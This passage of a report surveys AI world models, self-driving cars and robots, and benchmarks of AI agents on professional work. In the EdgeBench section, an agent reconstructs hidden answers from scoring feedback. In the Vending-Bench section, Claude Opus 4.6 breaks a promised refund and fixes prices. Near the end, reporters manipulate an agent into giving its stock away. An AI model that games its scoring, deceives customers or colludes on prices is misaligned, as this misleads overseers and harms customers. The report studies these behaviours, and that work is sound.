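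In these experiments, a flawed simulator might cause a bad result. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, ruled that out by giving an exact copy of the environment to nine models that can interpret images. The models could try any action in the copy without consequences. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes onto targets and controlling a robot arm.

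| Model | Success without the copy | Success with it | Tasks in which it used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with a perfect simulator than without one. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only slightly, though GPT-5's success on the frozen lake task rose from 77 to 89 per cent. When Qian and colleagues required models to simulate before acting, performance fell further. The models got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without acting, or used the simulator to confirm a guess instead of comparing several options. Those that used it most often in a task tended to fail, but hard tasks probably also prompt more use.

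This is a serious problem for the fourth step. These language models had a perfect model of their domain and a machine's speed, but most of them couldn't use the two to make better decisions. The study covered no Claude or Gemini models and nothing later than GPT-5, so newer systems may do better. The design also matters. MuZero uses a fixed procedure to choose which moves to simulate and to combine the results, and Rodionov's agents pass their simulated games to a planning program. Qian and colleagues left all of this to the language model.

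Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, doubt that agents should predict their surroundings in such detail. An agent that can run a test and read the output gains little from predicting it. They think the bigger problem is that an agent accepts an unsupported assumption as fact, or sticks to a plan that the evidence has contradicted, and the mistake then stays in its history. Their model therefore predicts whether a proposed step will help with the task, and rewrites the step if it won't. On six benchmarks, this raised the average scores of three agents by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative. Their approach resembles MuZero's, which predicts the value of a move rather than the appearance of the board. But it suits software, where most actions are easy to try, better than decisions such as signing a shop lease, which a manager can't do just to see what happens.

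A model is also useful for deciding what to find out. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) studied this with 42 human players and a cooperative version of the game Battleship. A Captain, who can't see the ships, chooses between firing and asking a question. A Spotter, who can see everything, may answer only yes or no, since otherwise the Captain could simply ask where all the ships are. If the Captain thinks the answer will be yes with probability $p$, and the Spotter is always right, the question is expected to yield

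$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, but only 0.54 when it is one eighth. To ask good questions, the Captain therefore has to know which arrangements of ships are still plausible. Tests that score only the prediction of the next state don't measure this skill, and a new shop manager with one afternoon to question the previous owner would need a lot of it.

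### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in an article in the French magazine Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Zidan, Pan and colleagues set out the case against them in *World Models* (2026). Text captures little of a physical world that is continuous and full of detail. Language models also generally lack a lasting representation of the state of the world, reason poorly about causes, and struggle to plan far ahead. Animals routinely manage all three. LeCun proposes to build AI around a world model that infers what it can't see and predicts the results of imagined actions. It would predict an abstract summary of the future rather than every detail.

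Sutskever has expressed the opposing view, that a system can't predict text really well without modelling whatever produced it. The Qwen team goes further and treats language models as a suitable foundation for world models. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, since LeCun has founded a company to build world models and Alibaba develops language models.

LeCun objects both to text as a source of knowledge and to learning by generating the next item, and the evidence bears on the two objections differently. Othello-GPT is evidence against a strong form of the first, because it learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone. The taxi and orbit networks learned from directions and planetary paths, which have little to do with text. Their failures support the second objection, at least for small networks. A network that learned to predict video frame by frame might fail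 in the same way.

The claims about memory, causes and planning are partly out of date. A small language model with suitable training tracked a household almost perfectly, and Astra kept compact notes on the rules of games it had to work out for itself. But every model did worst on causal links in the hardest version of the *World Agent* test, and long predictions were poor throughout. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* adds that the simulation results don't address Sutton's main worry, whether a system can go on learning without forgetting what it knew.

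None of these experiments tests LeCun's central claim, which is about the physical world. Their households and laboratories consist of sentences that a program wrote according to fixed rules, so a model that predicts them perfectly may still contain no information about how hard to grip a wet cup. But for work that already takes place in text, such as comparing suppliers' prices or answering customers' emails, it matters much less that text records so little of the physical world. Even if LeCun is right about what human-level intelligence requires, language models could still outperform people at a good deal of that work.

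## Records of self-driving cars and robots in bounded domains

Self-driving cars and robots have to predict the physical world, which LeCun's side of the argument says text captures poorly. A city street is also an open domain, because nobody has listed everything that can happen on one and drivers rely on unwritten customs, such as a wave that means "you go first". Companies have made driving manageable for machines by limiting where and when their cars drive.

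### The operational design domain

Engineers call the conditions in which a car may drive itself its operational design domain. These might be certain streets in certain cities, up to a certain speed, at certain hours, and never in snow. A car that leaves these conditions, or can't continue safely within them, has to bring itself to a safe state, usually by pulling over.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how the usual scale of driving automation depends on the conditions in which a car can drive itself. A Level 2 car needs a driver who watches the road all the time, and a Level 3 car needs one who can take over on request. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so in all conditions, but none exists yet. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi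 service with Level 4 cars.

The boundary removes some situations but leaves the domain open-ended, since a child can still run into the road on a permitted street in good weather. The car therefore has to predict what other road users will do. It typically detects them with cameras, radar and lasers, and assigns probabilities to several paths that each might take. A map made in advance can show the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the car mainly has to work out what is moving and what has changed.

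If path $i$ has probability $p_i$, and action $a$ would then have cost $C(a,i)$, the car should choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$\min_a \sum_i p_i\,C(a,i).$$

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb. Slowing down delays the car by two seconds and always prevents a collision. Carrying on causes no delay, but if the pedestrian steps out, the car hits them, which is as bad as a delay of 100,000 seconds. The car should then slow down whenever the chance of the pedestrian stepping out is above 1 in 50,000. It should slow down whether the true chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, so a rough model of pedestrians is enough. Rough models can work in driving because slowing down or stopping is usually safe and causes little delay, whatever other road users do.

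Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program the cars to stop when unsure and ask remote staff for help.

### Waymo's crash record

By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to the trade outlet EVwire. The table compares Waymo's claims about those miles with the findings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

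| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Those a person would typically report to the police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Those with an injury | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | Over 220 million | Those with an injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | Over 220 million | Those with a serious injury or worse | 94% fewer |

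The last figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo says human drivers would have had 45 more, which implies about 48 crashes for people and 3 for its cars. If such crashes occur independently, a count of 3 is compatible with a true reduction of about 82 to 99 per cent.

IIHS had to correct for differences in reporting to make its comparison fair. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report many minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported. The researchers first removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept 22 per cent. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. At the human rate there would have been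 about 200, so Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded more than 130 of its crashes. Allowing only for chance variation in the count of 64, the reduction is between roughly 59 and 75 per cent.

The result covers only Waymo because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish it.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and separates crashes into 11 types. Its human baseline comes from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. Waymo describes the paper as its own research and says it found substantial reductions in crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, whoever was at fault. Waymo later reported on its website 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured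 pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. IIHS's study matters more for the overall claim because Waymo did not write it, and its results are in the same direction.

The human baseline in these comparisons is the average of all drivers on the road, including those who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A sober taxi driver with twenty years' experience would be harder to beat, and neither study tests whether Waymo's cars outperform drivers like that. The average driver is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but the experienced taxi driver may be a better one for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a human driver.

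### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that a choice was safe. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

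Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo announced a citywide suspension of service a little after seven that evening, and that its cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon.

If cars ask for remote help too often, most of the fleet can end up standing still, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request takes a minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, about eight of the staff are busy at a time, and hardly any car waits. If each car instead needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 20 cars a minute. Each car then drives for ten minutes, waits for 39 and gets help for one, so about four in five cars are standing still at any time.

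The cars could therefore mostly handle a dark junction, but the whole fleet faced them at the same time. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The distinction helps locate the fault, but either kind of failure leaves drivers stuck behind stationary taxis. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a research centre on the internet and society, some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may struggle with this, since one car may have to move before another can.

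The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that it is dangerous for cars to lose contact with remote staff, particularly in an earthquake, flood or fire. A system that relies on people for situations it can't handle well needs them most in such emergencies, which can also disrupt its contact with them.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and would adapt them to its current size. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out, and promised to revise its emergency procedures. The power-cut information adds only one feature to the model's description of the situation, which is whether the whole district has lost power. Waymo learned how much it needed that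 feature only after its cars had blocked traffic.

Crash statistics mostly miss an event like this, because a stationary taxi that delays an ambulance hasn't crashed. Once Waymo had suspended the service, its cars also stopped accumulating miles in difficult conditions, while many people still had to drive. The operational design domain therefore protects Waymo's safety record as well as the public. Stopping caused little disruption for the car at the kerb in the earlier example, but it causes much more when hundreds of cars do it in the same streets.

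### New cities

Waymo's first public service began in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles a year later and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024. The project took 11 years to reach its first city and four more to add the next three, so the system evidently reuses much of what it learned in one city when it moves to another.

Its advantage over human drivers varies by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. San Francisco's streets may be harder to drive, or, as Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests, the difference could come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

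It takes a long time to find out how safe the cars are in a new city. On Waymo's figures, people have a serious crash about once every 4.6 million miles. Even with no serious crashes, the cars would have to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that they have fewer serious crashes per mile than people. Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in less than a month, but a city with a tenth of the fleet's driving would need about eight months. Until then, the case for the cars' safety there depends on assuming that the new streets resemble those where the cars have already driven.

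### Robots in warehouses

A company can limit a robot's surroundings much more tightly than a car's, because it often owns the building. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets and packs them into compartments at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help with the few items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent. On 10,000 items a day, a 99 per cent success rate would mean 100 failures, and a 99.9 per cent rate would mean 10.

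Robots perform worse when a task involves more variation or precision. A humanoid robot from the company Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent, but took about four times as long as an average worker. Nobody had shown a robot assembling a whole piece of flat-pack furniture. In the closest demonstration, the robot positioned one type of plank and a person put in all the screws.

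Rivière and Denain argue that slowness is not the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But a robot working those hours matches one person on an eight-hour shift only if it is at most two and a half times slower. Figure's robot would sort about as much in 20 hours as a worker does in five. Whether the robot is worthwhile depends on its price.

### A robot arm and a person operating it

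Arkhangelskiy (2026) compared robots with people under unusually well-controlled conditions in *PhAIL*, the Physical AI Leaderboard. The task is to move objects from one bin to another using a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The objects are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, which differ in how they bend and how they can be gripped. Four models learned the task from the same set of about 13 hours of demonstrations. For the human baseline, a person operated the same arm by remote control.

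A scheduler chose at random which model ran next, and the supervisor did not know which one it was. The main measure was the average time to move one item, with each item's time capped at 240 seconds. An item that the robot dropped and could not retrieve counted as 240 seconds. For example, a robot that moves nine items in 20 seconds each and loses the tenth averages 42 seconds.

| Operator of the arm | Average time per item (95% interval) | Runs ended by a safety stop |
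|---|---|---|
| Person | 10.5 s (10.3–10.8) | Not reported |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s (69.0–86.4) | 4.2% |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 77.7 s (69.2–87.0) | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s (85.8–117.6) | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s (147.0–185.6) | 18.6% |

The best models were about seven times slower than the person. The person used the same arm, so the difference must come from what the models perceived, predicted or decided, or how quickly they did so. Arkhangelskiy used each model's standard training recipe without adjusting it to the task, so a company that tuned one carefully might get better results.

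Speed and reliability can also give different rankings. ACT came third on average time, but of the four models it was the most likely to be faster than the person when one attempt by each was picked at random. It had many quick successes, but its slow attempts and failures raised its average time. Reporting only how fast a robot is when it succeeds could therefore make a rather unreliable robot look better than a person.

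Moving the camera and the bin from opposite sides to the same side, or the reverse, changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. This is the most informative result about coverage, because a person who can pick up a spoon hardly notices which side the bin is on. For GR00T, this small distribution shift mattered more than the choice between the two leading models.

### Robots in homes

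Homes change constantly, and owners won't want to retrain a robot every time they buy new saucepans. Rivière and Denain consider tidying and folding laundry, which was once a standard example of what machines do badly, to be the household tasks closest to real use. Models from the company Physical Intelligence have done both tasks in homes and with objects that were not in their training data.

Robots have progressed faster than some experts expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as hanging up a shirt and unlocking a door with a key, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. The company says it needed less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks, but admits that its robots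 were often inconsistent. Rivière and Denain put their average success rate at about 52 per cent. In the recordings, the robot turns its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock, whereas a household would need a robot that could open the household's own door nearly every time.

In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a test of how well general language models control robots. Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at a task before being tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and they racked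 five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

The main difficulty was gripping. Every model that got a box onto a shelf did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms, without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile. The models had the right information in words but did not turn it into the right movements, which supports LeCun's doubts about text as a source of physical knowledge. The software between the model and the robot may also have contributed to the failures. In another company's experiment with real robot arms, OpenAI's Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, and in ten of ten with better control software. Its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still far slower than a person.

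### A drone with very little to model

Speed and precision are only part of what makes tasks in the physical world difficult. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology that won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and posted faster times than three former human world champions. It flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds, at up to about 63 miles an hour, with a single camera and no stored map.

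The drone's control network learned by trial and error in a simulator that contained physics but no scenery. A separate network found the gates in the camera image and estimated the drone's position. Together, the networks needed to represent little more than the drone's motion and the gates ahead. Racing requires a much smaller model than putting a shirt in a washing machine, even though most people can do only the second. The drone needs very accurate predictions over a fraction of a second, whereas the laundry robot has to predict how any of thousands of garments will fold, slip and catch.

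### Widening the boundary

A developer who wants a robot to work in more places needs data on more situations. ACE Robotics is a Chinese company that builds world models for hotels and shops. Its chairman, Wang Xiaogang, estimates in CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt* that the company could eventually need about 10 million hours of recordings, or more than 1,100 years, which is around 100 times what it has. It records people at work in businesses, including people in shops picking up products and putting them in baskets. It also keeps recordings of mistakes, such as a dropped jar, because they show what failure looks like.

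Rare events are harder to record. Huawei, which supplies driving software to more than 25 car brands, also trains on unusual traffic situations generated in a simulator. This helps with events that an engineer can imagine. A simulator could easily have included a dark traffic light before December 2025, but to reproduce the jam in San Francisco, it would also have had to simulate the fleet's remote staff.

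Training on video may reduce the amount of robot data that a new task requires. In a press release, mimic robotics says that its FLUX-mimic system starts with a video-generation model, which has already learned a good deal about how objects move, and adds a second component trained to turn the predicted video into robot actions. The company claims that a task can take as little as 30 minutes of robot data, where earlier methods needed 30 hours or more. The carmaker Audi has been testing the system on soft parts that conventional robots can't handle. If the claim holds up, a factory could train a robot separately for each workstation. A home has no fixed workstations, so a robot there would have to handle a new sink or a different brand of washing machine without an extra half hour of data.

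## Tests and trials of AI agents on paid work

Accountants, lawyers and programmers do most of their work on a computer, as do many other paid workers, so an AI agent can receive the same files and attempt the same job without a robot. How open-ended the job is depends on how much someone else has already decided. A clerk who gets the data, a template and a deadline has little left to find out, while the manager of a small shop has to decide which jobs are worth doing.

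### Tasks with full instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, compares AI models with professionals. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and drew on work they had done in their jobs. Each task consists of a request, usually with files, and the professional's finished product. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked that product against a model's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

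The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Because ties count, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 40 per cent and tie 20 per cent, for a score of 60 per cent. Opus 4.1 was therefore behind the professionals, but GPT-5.5 appears to be well ahead of them.

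OpenAI both designed the test and published these scores. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok's work occasionally included its name. They agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. A preference for the models' style could explain some of GPT-5.5's lead, though probably not all of it.

Many of the early failures had little to do with knowledge of the occupation. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and it inspected its finished documents only 15 per cent of the time. A prompt telling it to check them raised that to 97 per cent and got rid of the squares. Better prompting and a few changes to the software around the model raised its win rate by about five points. The win rate treats all losses alike, but other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated about 3 per cent of them catastrophic,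 a category that includes insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves. A professional takes $H = 404$ minutes over an average task. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, so its time $M$ was about 4.5 minutes. But somebody has to review the result, which takes $R = 109$ minutes, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. GPT-5 won outright with probability $w = 0.39$, so the overall speed-up is

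$$\frac{H}{M+R+(1-w)H} = \frac{404}{4.5+109+0.61\times 404} \approx 1.12.$$

A model 90 times faster than a person therefore saves about a tenth of the person's time. Even a model that always won would make the work only 3.6 times faster, unless reviewing it also became quicker. Speed is one of the machine's advantages in the fourth step of the argument, but requiring a person to approve the work removes most of that advantage.

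GDPval's requests also define most of the domain for the model in advance, because they explain what to produce and where to find the data. In a further experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length and left out much of this guidance. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The paper does not report how professionals would have done with the shorter requests.

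A later version of the test, run by Artificial Analysis, compares models only with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with a rating of 1866 on Elo, a scale borrowed from chess. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes one older model at 1600 and rates the others relative to it, so the ratings don't measure how the newest models compare with people. Ratings can also change without any obvious change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor on an earlier edition, but about 90 points above it on a test of multi-week projects with thousands of files. Astra took only 24 turns on each GDPval task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have put less work into the short tasks.

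METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. Its tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success. METR estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of $t$ at which an agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty in terms of a person's time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

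METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer reliably rank the strongest models.

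An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on an ordinary day's work.

### Whole projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

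Some agents handed in corrupt files or left out parts of the project, which are failures of tools or reliability. Others delivered everything the client had asked for, but not to a professional standard. Those agents are now several generations old. The comparison also favors the freelancers, because every project in the set has a finished human version, and freelancers who missed the deadline or had their work rejected are left out.

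Agents' Last Exam is a newer test of long professional tasks, co-led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the test's 122 public tasks include laying out a circuit board, finding the fault in a payment system and calculating legal fees from a billing register. A program checks each result against a hidden reference. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November 2026 leaderboard, passing 56 tasks (45.9 per cent). Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 53, and GPT-6 Astra passed 52. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

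Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4 per cent on average, including partial credit. If a passed task earns full marks, the 66 tasks it failed averaged about 58 per cent. The agents evidently get a long way into many tasks they don't finish. How useful that is depends on the job, since a colleague can finish a half-drawn circuit board but may not notice a wrong sum in a legal bill.

The leaderboard has no human score. A typical professional might pass more than 46 per cent of the tasks, or might pass fewer because of the unfamiliar computer and strict marking program. The leaderboard also gives little information about why agents fail. MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5 per cent of the tasks in both harnesses listed for it, which suggests that tools are not always the cause.

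Automatic marking makes the scores more consistent, but it again treats open-ended tasks as if they had a set answer. A hidden reference answer works well for legal fees, which have a correct total. But the test also includes a video storyboard, which the program compares with a reference list of shots, and a client might prefer a storyboard that departed from that list.

Snorkel AI lists lower scores for tests that scatter or withhold some of the evidence. The best model passed 30.5 per cent of a set of insurance decisions and 27.8 per cent of a set of manufacturing decisions. These tests differ from Agents' Last Exam in other ways, so scattered or missing evidence may explain only part of the gap.

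### Twelve hours with feedback

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has 134 tasks in which an agent can revise its work after feedback, as a freelancer usually does with a client. Nineteen are in professional work, such as checking insurance claims for fraud rings. The agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests without limit and submit its work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. In some of the professional tasks, the comments imitate several rounds of review by a client. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company ByteDance, ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far.

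| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Averaged over all tasks, each model's score closely follows the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

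where $t$ is now the time the agent has spent, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and $\beta$ is the steepness. The curve looks like an S if each step along the time axis doubles the time. On an ordinary clock the later gains simply get smaller and smaller.

To explain the shape, the researchers treat a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier. A program that runs at all, for example, makes it possible to look for bugs. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned. Progress depends both on what it has to build on, $x$, and on what remains, $1-x$:

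$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta x(1-x).$$

Progress is slow when $x$ is 0.1, fastest at 0.5, and slow again at 0.9. The logarithm appears because the researchers assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies how much an agent must search.

A curve through Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours has a ceiling of about 54 and a midpoint of about 50 minutes, and it correctly predicts the score of 51.3 at 12 hours. If the curve continued to hold, another 60 hours would add only two or three points.

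The researchers recorded how long experts worked on many of the tasks, 57 hours on average, but the paper doesn't compare the models with human scores. Opus 4.8's average of 54 therefore doesn't mean that it can do 54 per cent of what an expert can. The researchers chose tasks on which no current agent could get full marks, and some have no known best solution. An average of 54 could mean that an agent half-completes every task, or that it completes half of them and makes no progress on the rest.

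The fitted ceiling may not be permanent either. *EdgeBench* warns that with more time, agents might find approaches that a curve fitted to 12 hours of data can't predict. Several other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, and they may level off at different scores. The very close fit is also less surprising than it looks, because an average of many best-so-far scores can never fall and is bound to be fairly smooth.

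Giving Opus 4.8 more memory, with a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, raised its 12-hour score by 4.4 points on 42 tasks. Another experiment tested whether the agent learned during a run or just had many chances to be lucky. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six fresh two-hour runs scored 36.1, so the agent was using what it had found out. EBR-bench, the board-game test, at first showed no such benefit from practice.

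Newer models also seem to learn faster. On 18 tasks where all the models started from similar scores, the gain over the first two hours roughly doubled every three months between September 2025 and spring 2026.

Some agents learned to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. During development, one agent had to predict how a fluid would flow past a cylinder. Without modelling the fluid, it used the errors reported for more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers and got a perfect score. The best attempt based on physics got 0.165 out of 1. The researchers changed or removed the tasks where they found such tricks.

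Keeping the best score so far also means that failed attempts don't lower the result. In a run that reconstructed a signal from a gravitational-wave detector, only 27 of GPT-5.5's 224 submissions made a noticeable improvement, and the other 197 only took up time. A shop that got the same share of its orders wrong would go out of business.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had them run both simulated and real businesses. In its simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent must find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844.

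Some runs fell far below that average. In its worst run, Claude ended with less than it started with, and every model had runs that went wrong. Agents forgot orders or assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause. An agent can know a lot about vending machines in general and still have a wrong model of the current state, for example if it believes its machine is full when it isn't.

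A second version of the simulation lasts a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with an average of about $8,000, then a record, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and in a version with competitors it arranged to fix prices. It did these things in pursuit of the goal it had been given, not because it failed to predict what would happen, but few owners would want a shop run this way.

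In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

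Several errors came from misjudging customers. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola that staff could take free from a nearby fridge. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, Claude announced an end to discounts, then resumed them within days.

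Other errors had different causes. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, partly because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. A better procedure could prevent this. It also told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist, and claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. These last two errors look more like failures of reliability than gaps in its knowledge of shops.

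The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent got a customer database and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It had to research both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. Nobody can say exactly how much the models and the procedures each contributed, because they changed together, but Anthropic considered the required checks one of the most useful changes.

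A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. One might expect this if both agents misjudge people in the same way. The agents were also keen to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts.

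Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its stock, and it lost more than $1,000. The reporters were looking for weaknesses, like the Go players who learned to trap KataGo. The profitable weeks in Anthropic's offices are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do with customers who wanted to cheat it. Negotiation experiments in which AI agents deal only with each other don't test for this risk either.

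### Context that workers carry in their heads

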